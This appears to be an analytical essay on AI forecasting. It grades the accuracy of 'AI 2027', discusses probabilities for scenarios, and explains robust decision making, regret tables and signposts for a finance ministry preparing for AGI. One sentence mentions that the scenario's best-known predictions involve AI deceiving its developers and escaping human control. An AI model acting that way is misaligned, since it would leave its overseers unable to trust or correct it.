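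The scenario's most interesting error concerns China, whose technical position the authors described fairly well but whose government's response they misjudged. In the story, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise AI research. A new development zone at the world's largest nuclear power plant receives more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips. In August the authors, who say they are not experts on China, concluded that they would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. They thought their estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, about 12 percent, still looked reasonable.

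The authors called their forecast of public interest in AI their biggest error. They had expected interest to rise on a particular survey, which showed no change. They suspect they chose a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. Like the error about China, this one concerns a response to AI. Two errors are weak evidence, but they fit Wise's finding that people predict technologies better than their effects.

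#### What the percentages mean

The overall score depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. The first-round score of 58 to 66 percent came from averaging the results by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. Grouping them was sensible because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, but a less scrupulous grader could have reported a higher figure.

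The result also depends on the measure used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104 percent of the scenario's pace according to one version of the authors' model, but at 66 percent according to the graph they first published, which contained an error. In August they also removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65 percent to between 70 and 90 percent may partly reflect a different set of predictions.

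The authors used the score to adjust their dates. In the story, AI takes over its own development during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the take-off to the end of 2027 and its end to mid-2029.

This adjustment assumes that the world is following the same path more slowly. It makes sense for revenue or benchmark scores, but not for China's national project, which may never happen. It also assumes that the early pace helps predict the later one. "AI 2027" based most of its predictions for 2025 and 2026 on extending trends, and warned that 2027 was much harder to predict because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. It said that year's developments could plausibly happen five times faster or slower than in its story.

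Later revenue figures were close to those in the story. The story's leading company reaches $55 billion in annual revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so at least one of them had $50 billion or more.

#### How much the grades prove

The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the grades. They were open about their misses, but people tend to read their own vague sentences generously. One reader asked how they could grade the prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was in the lead. The same reader took the claim that companies would update their models "frequently" to mean every day or week, and would have given it a B or B−. The authors also admit that a passage on how companies train AI to follow written principles was already true when they published it.

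A separate survey of forecasters provides a baseline. Its participants expected a score of 88 percent on the coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about the test, but it was nearly right about OpenAI's revenue, whereas the survey participants underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. This suggests that the paper's authors are good forecasters. It doesn't show that writing a story helped them, because they could have extended the same trends without one. Testing that would require similar forecasters to answer the same questions with and without writing a scenario.

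Most of the predictions graded so far concern what AI can do, how much computing power it uses and how much money it earns. Many of the social predictions were not yet due in August. For example, the scenario has the stock market up 30 percent, the job market for junior software engineers in turmoil and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington by the end of 2026. The predictions that made the scenario famous, about AI deceiving its developers and escaping human control, come later still.

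#### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It described each year up to 2026. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, calls the earlier scenario surprisingly successful, though wrong about many things. It credits him with predicting that AI would reason in written steps, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each question, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He also predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips. Such controls are a government's response to the technology, so this prediction suggests that forecasters can sometimes get second-order effects right.

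Other predictions in the essay were less accurate or are hard to grade. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, but Meta's program Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to help divide the internet into separate ideological territories. How far that has happened, and how much of it is due to AI, is debatable.

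The essay is the best-known evidence that a detailed AI scenario can be accurate several years ahead, but it became well known largely because its predictions were accurate. A fair test would include every comparable scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones, and someone other than the author would choose which predictions to count.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Many planners refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios. Chermack, Schoemaker, Phadnis and colleagues present scenario planning as a way to manage uncertainty without trying to predict the future. One practical argument against probabilities is that executives who see them may prepare only for the most likely scenario, which defeats the purpose of writing several. Readers may also take precise figures as a sign of knowledge that nobody has.

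Some sceptics go further and doubt that a unique event has a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues trace this view to John Stuart Mill and Keynes in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (2019). Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on which other events we compare it with. In the forecasting tournament, people gave useful probabilities for one-off events such as a particular prime minister's resignation, which supports this reply for short periods. The tournament can't settle the question for AGI, because people disagree about which past events are comparable.

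If scenarios have no stated probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Readers will form their own impressions of how likely each scenario is, and the conjunction fallacy suggests that they will judge the most vivid one to be the most likely. A decision-maker who spends money on preparing for one scenario instead of another is already treating some outcomes as more important or more likely, and stating probabilities for those outcomes lets other people challenge the estimates.

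Part of the dispute comes from confusing a story with the group of futures it represents. The five office-work scenarios illustrate the difference. The figures below come from multiplying two earlier invented estimates, a 92 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2125 and the chance of each of the four combinations of spread and control if it does.

| Group of futures | Scenario that represents it | Probability of the group |
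|---|---|---|
| Fast spread, concentrated control | The Utility | 28% |
| Fast spread, dispersed control | The Bazaar | 18% |
| Slow spread, concentrated control | The Toll Road | 18% |
| Slow spread, dispersed control | The Long Refit | 28% |
| No AGI by 2125 | The Ban | 8% |

The groups cover every possibility and do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent. Each story is far less likely than the group it belongs to. The Utility belongs to the group in which spread is fast and control is concentrated, which has a probability of 28 percent. In the story, four companies give the government a third of their shares, and the dividends later pay for a citizens' income. If that has a 10 percent chance within the group, the story has a probability of less than 3 percent, even before counting its other details. A planner can therefore accept 28 percent for the group while rightly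 rejecting it for the story.

Writers can also give probabilities for milestones, such as AI doing most remote office work by 2040, and leave the rest of the narrative without numbers. Readers then know which claims the writers are willing to be scored on. The writers can ask executives to discuss all the scenarios before seeing any probabilities, to keep them from planning only for the most likely group.

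These probabilities become less useful for later dates. For the next ten years, trends and base rates can give a forecaster good reasons to put 60 percent on one group of futures and 10 percent on another. If the forecaster has no reason to favour any of five groups in the 2090s, giving each 20 percent adds almost nothing to the list of futures.

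## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

A finance ministry that has no reason to think one group of futures more likely than another still has to decide whether to reform its taxes. It can look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well in every future it can describe, even if other plans would do better in some of them. It can't pick the plan with the best average result, because calculating that average requires probabilities it doesn't have.

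### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a way to search for robust plans by computer. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", when people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely various conditions are, or which outcomes are better. Analysts go through these steps:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and build a model that links them.
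2. Run a promising plan through the model under many combinations of assumptions.
3. Search for the futures in which the plan does worst.
4. Revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again.
5. When revision stops helping, calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

Probabilities enter only at the last step. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions.

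Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future:

Regret = score of the best plan in that future − score of the chosen plan in that future

Some futures are bad whatever anyone does. A plan can score poorly in one of them and still have zero regret, because no other plan would have done better.

### Growth and pollution to 2100

Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the problem of growing the world economy over a century without ruining the environment. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which tracks income, population and pollution in rich and poor countries. Pollution harms the environment once it passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Governments can pay to make pollution per unit of output fall faster, and later governments can respond when damage appears. Because people disagree about what matters, the researchers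 scored each future in four ways, counting either the rich countries or the whole world, with or without environmental quality.

They began with 16 fixed plans, each of which sped up the decline in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. A plan called Slight Speed-Up did well in all three scenarios they borrowed from an environmental research group. But it failed badly in many other futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell, including some that differed only slightly from one of the three. A more aggressive plan worked in those futures but wasted money in others where the problem would mostly have gone away without it. None of the 16 was robust. Testing a plan against only four or five scenarios can miss failures like these.

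The next plans adjusted to events. No Increase set a pollution target for 2010, to be met by whatever means necessary. This worked better, but a computer search turned up a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost ten times as much as in the past, and the policy wrecked their economies. Lempert and colleagues then designed Safety Valve, which had the same target but relaxed it if the cost in either region exceeded 1 percent of GDP.

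Safety Valve had high regret, which they defined as more than 2 percent, in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, the environment is fragile, governments in poor countries ignore public health, and epidemics devastate the population. A plan with looser targets and no limit on costs did best on average across the 51. Lempert and colleagues calculated that policymakers should switch to it only if they thought each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The combined probability of the 51 would then be about

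(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19 percent

Policymakers therefore don't have to agree on a probability. They only have to agree on whether it is above or below 19 percent.

Lempert and colleagues also asked others at RAND to think of surprises that might defeat the Safety Valve plan. They suggested a technological breakthrough in 2030, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and doesn't care about nature. Allowing for the breakthrough cut the required ratio from ten to five, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 12 percent. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time the others would have found a surprise that cast real doubt on the plan. They present the case as a demonstration and do not recommend the plan to governments.

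### When the model leaves something out

Running a model thousands of times cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out. Wonderland does not include education, so Lempert and colleagues could not test whether better schools would help. They considered using International Futures, a far more detailed model covering 162 countries. But its equations assume that markets work well throughout the century, so it cannot show whether a policy would prevent a market breakdown.

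The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose a ministry models wages, profits and taxes but leaves out the possibility that few people will be able to check AI's work. A plan to let AI assess every tax return might then look robust in a million runs. Sytsma's simulations have a similar gap because they assume AI is safe.

Analysts can reduce this risk by listing effects with a futures wheel before building the model, and by keeping some far-fetched futures. Lempert and colleagues argue that leaving out an important future does more harm than including an impossible one, which analysts can remove later. However, adding futures changes how often a strategy fails in the tests. Safety Valve failed in 2 percent of the futures tested, but that figure depends on which futures the researchers chose to generate, so it is not the probability that Safety Valve would fail.

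### A regret table

People can also compare regrets by hand. Suppose the finance ministry has three plans. Heavy preparation means introducing new taxes and paying for large retraining programmes now. Waiting means doing nothing until the effects of AGI appear. The staged plan starts with cheap steps, such as drafting laws and collecting data, and delays expensive ones until there are signs they are needed. The table gives each plan an invented score out of 100 in three scenarios, with its regret in brackets.

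| Plan | Early AGI, fast effects | Early AGI, slow effects | Late AGI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation | 70 (0) | 60 (5) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Waiting | 0 (70) | 50 (15) | 80 (0) | 70 |
| Staged plan | 60 (10) | 65 (0) | 70 (10) | 10 |

Heavy preparation scores badly if AGI arrives late because preparing too soon has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can discourage research and favour large companies that can afford to comply. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument for preparing early, just in case, can justify almost any amount of spending.

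A ministry that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible should choose the staged plan. But if warning comes late, the plan's score in the first scenario falls from 60. If it falls below 30, the plan's regret there exceeds 40, and heavy preparation becomes the better choice.

A ministry that trusts its probabilities can instead compare the expected value of each action, by multiplying the action's score in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results.

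| Probability of early and fast, early and slow, late | Heavy preparation | Waiting | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 56.7 | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 66.0 | 13.0 | 61.5 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 44.5 | 71.5 | 68.8 |

The staged plan has the highest expected value unless the ministry is fairly confident that AGI will have early, fast effects or that it will come late. Where another plan has a higher expected value in this table, the staged plan is less than five points behind. If the three scenarios are equally likely, heavy preparation becomes the better choice once late warning lowers the staged plan's first score below 35, so the two rules switch at similar points.

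The rules can also disagree sharply, because the largest regret does not depend on how likely a scenario is. Suppose late warning cuts the staged plan's first score to 25, and the chances are 1 percent for early AGI with fast effects, 9 percent for early AGI with slow effects and 90 percent for late AGI. Comparing the largest regrets favours heavy preparation, even though its expected value is 42, compared with 69 for the staged plan and 77 for waiting.

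The statistician L. J. Savage, who described the rule of minimising the largest regret, knew that it could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. In the pollution study, No Increase had the smallest maximum regret of any plan, yet in many futures it had higher regret than doing nothing. Lempert and colleagues therefore looked at each plan's worst case and also at how often and why it failed. A ministry should do the same when a single improbable scenario determines its choice.

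### Choosing signposts

The staged plan needs signposts, which are observable events or measures, named in advance, that show which scenario is unfolding. A signpost becomes a trigger when people agree beforehand how they will respond if it reaches a certain level. Each trigger needs a precise threshold and a trustworthy source. The finance ministry might use the following triggers, whose thresholds are invented.

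| Order of effect | Signpost | Threshold | Source | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (capability) | AI completes software projects alone | Half of the projects that take a person three weeks | Independent testers | Revise all forecasts within a month |
| First | AI does remote office work | 25% of working hours | Official survey of firms | Publish a draft tax law and expand retraining |
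| Second | Employees' share of national income falls | 51% or less for four quarters | National accounts | Put the new tax to parliament |
| Third | Other governments tax the use of AI | Three large trading partners | Published laws | Negotiate a common rate |

Earlier signposts give more warning, but they are weaker evidence about later effects. In the office-work chain, learning that AI had taken over the work changed the wage-tax forecast much less than learning that employees' share of income had fallen would have. An early signpost can therefore justify cheap steps that are easy to reverse, while expensive steps usually need stronger evidence.

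A threshold also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose the budget gets into trouble when employees' share falls to 45 percent, the share is falling by one point a year, and a new tax takes six years to pass and collect. The ministry then has to start when the share reaches 45 + 6 × 1 = 51 percent. If the share falls by two points a year, the threshold becomes 57 percent. The share started at 55 percent, so the ministry would have to act before it saw any fall.

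Different policies need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before its release. Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the programmes to deliver it. Funding for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

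Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. People often dispute a milestone's significance when it arrives, and nobody can fully foresee the circumstances that determine the right response. But the same history could be evidence that governments needed firmer commitments. One compromise is to automate responses that require few resources and, for those that require many, to commit officials to deciding by a fixed date and publishing their reasons.

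### Where RAND's proposed triggers stand

One of the two triggers that Sarma and colleagues proposed, AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, has probably happened for projects whose results are easy to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the leading model early that year could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Redwood Research estimates that models can complete software tasks about 20 times longer at the same success rate when the results are easy to check, which would raise the 12 hours to 240, or six working weeks. Newer models are better than the one Cotra described.

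AI is weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The trigger should therefore specify what kind of project counts, how often AI has to succeed and who checks the work.

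It is less clear whether AI already does more than half of AI research, RAND's other proposed trigger. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November, could fully automate AI research, but a model could do half of the research without being able to do all of it. "Half" is also ambiguous. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, and coding used to take up half of its researchers' time, then AI does only 45 percent of the research as measured by that time.

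One alternative is to measure how much faster people work with a newer model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up the same AI training program, using one of two models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The test covers only one easily checked task and does not measure what share of research AI does. But researchers could repeat it with each new model, which would make it a useful signpost.

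A signpost can also become unreliable just when people need it. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra cites has a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks. METR has since added longer ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A ministry should have a second measure ready before the first becomes unreliable.

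The source of a measurement matters too. One of Anthropic's own warning thresholds was AI doubling the speed of the company's research progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its August risk report, but called a greater speed-up plausible in a private version. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so it would be better to start a modest response at 1.5 and strengthen it as the estimate rises.

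### How much warning there may be

Newsroom America reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete on METR's test has doubled every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a ministry that reviews its signposts annually could see nothing alarming at one review and find the threshold far exceeded at the next. Moving from tasks that take a person one day (8 hours) to tasks that take three weeks (120 hours) requires log₂(15) ≈ 3.9 doublings, or about 16 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take 27 months, which is still too short to complete a tax reform that takes six years.

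Forecasters can also underestimate the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra expected the time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it a 20 percent chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what this could mean for governments by imagining twentieth-century history at ten times the actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a very different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some steps must be taken before the signs are clear. Agreements to share power after AGI, for example, may be possible only before it arrives.

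Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations will not be ready in time if these leaders are right, and they see this as a reason to start at once with the ones governments can finish quickly.

The finance ministry can also protect its staged plan by doing the slowest work first. It could pass the new tax now, with a clause that brings it into force only if employees' share falls below a set threshold. If this cuts the time needed to start collecting the tax from six years to one, and the share falls by two points a year, the threshold can be 45 + 1 × 2 = 47 percent instead of 57. If AGI comes late, the unused law will have cost little.

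### Revising the plan

The ministry might check measures of AI's abilities every three months and its economic signposts once a year. At each annual review, officials can work through four steps.

First, officials score the forecasts that have come due. They have to score all questions with the same deadline together, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027 but can't fail until 2030. If in 2028 they score only the events that have already happened, they will always conclude that they expected too little change. They can still revise a forecast early, as Cotra did, without treating the revision as a final score.

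The next step is to adjust the pace of each scenario. *AI 2027* applied a single pace to its whole story, but AI's abilities and its adoption can advance at different speeds. In The Utility, AGI arrives in 2030 and AI does most remote office work by 2036. Suppose that since 2026 AI's abilities have improved at 120 percent of the scenario's pace, while firms have adopted AI at 60 percent of it. At those rates, the four years until AGI shrink to 3.3 and the six years of adoption stretch to ten, so AGI arrives in 2029 but AI does not do most remote office work until 2039. Using the 90 percent average for both would put AGI in 2030, a year too late, and the office work in 2037, two years too early.

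Officials then drop any scenario that can no longer happen. If AGI arrives, they rule out The Ban and divide its 8 percent among the other four groups of futures in proportion to their existing probabilities. One wrong detail does not rule out a whole group. If three companies control AGI instead of the four in The Utility, control is still concentrated and the scenario needs only a small correction, but officials should drop the scenario if hundreds of firms share the computing power.

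Finally, officials add effects that nobody had listed. Tax inspectors, employers and benefit offices may notice these before economists do. Officials should also work out what share of the important developments since the last review were missing from their lists. If a quarter were missing, they should expect to miss a similar share in future and keep some money uncommitted.

A new effect can also make a signpost misleading. Suppose many former office workers become self-employed and use AI to serve several clients each. National accounts do not count their earnings as employees' pay, so employees' share could fall below 51 percent even if these workers earn as much as before. The ministry would then have to add self-employment earnings to the measure before using it to trigger a new tax.
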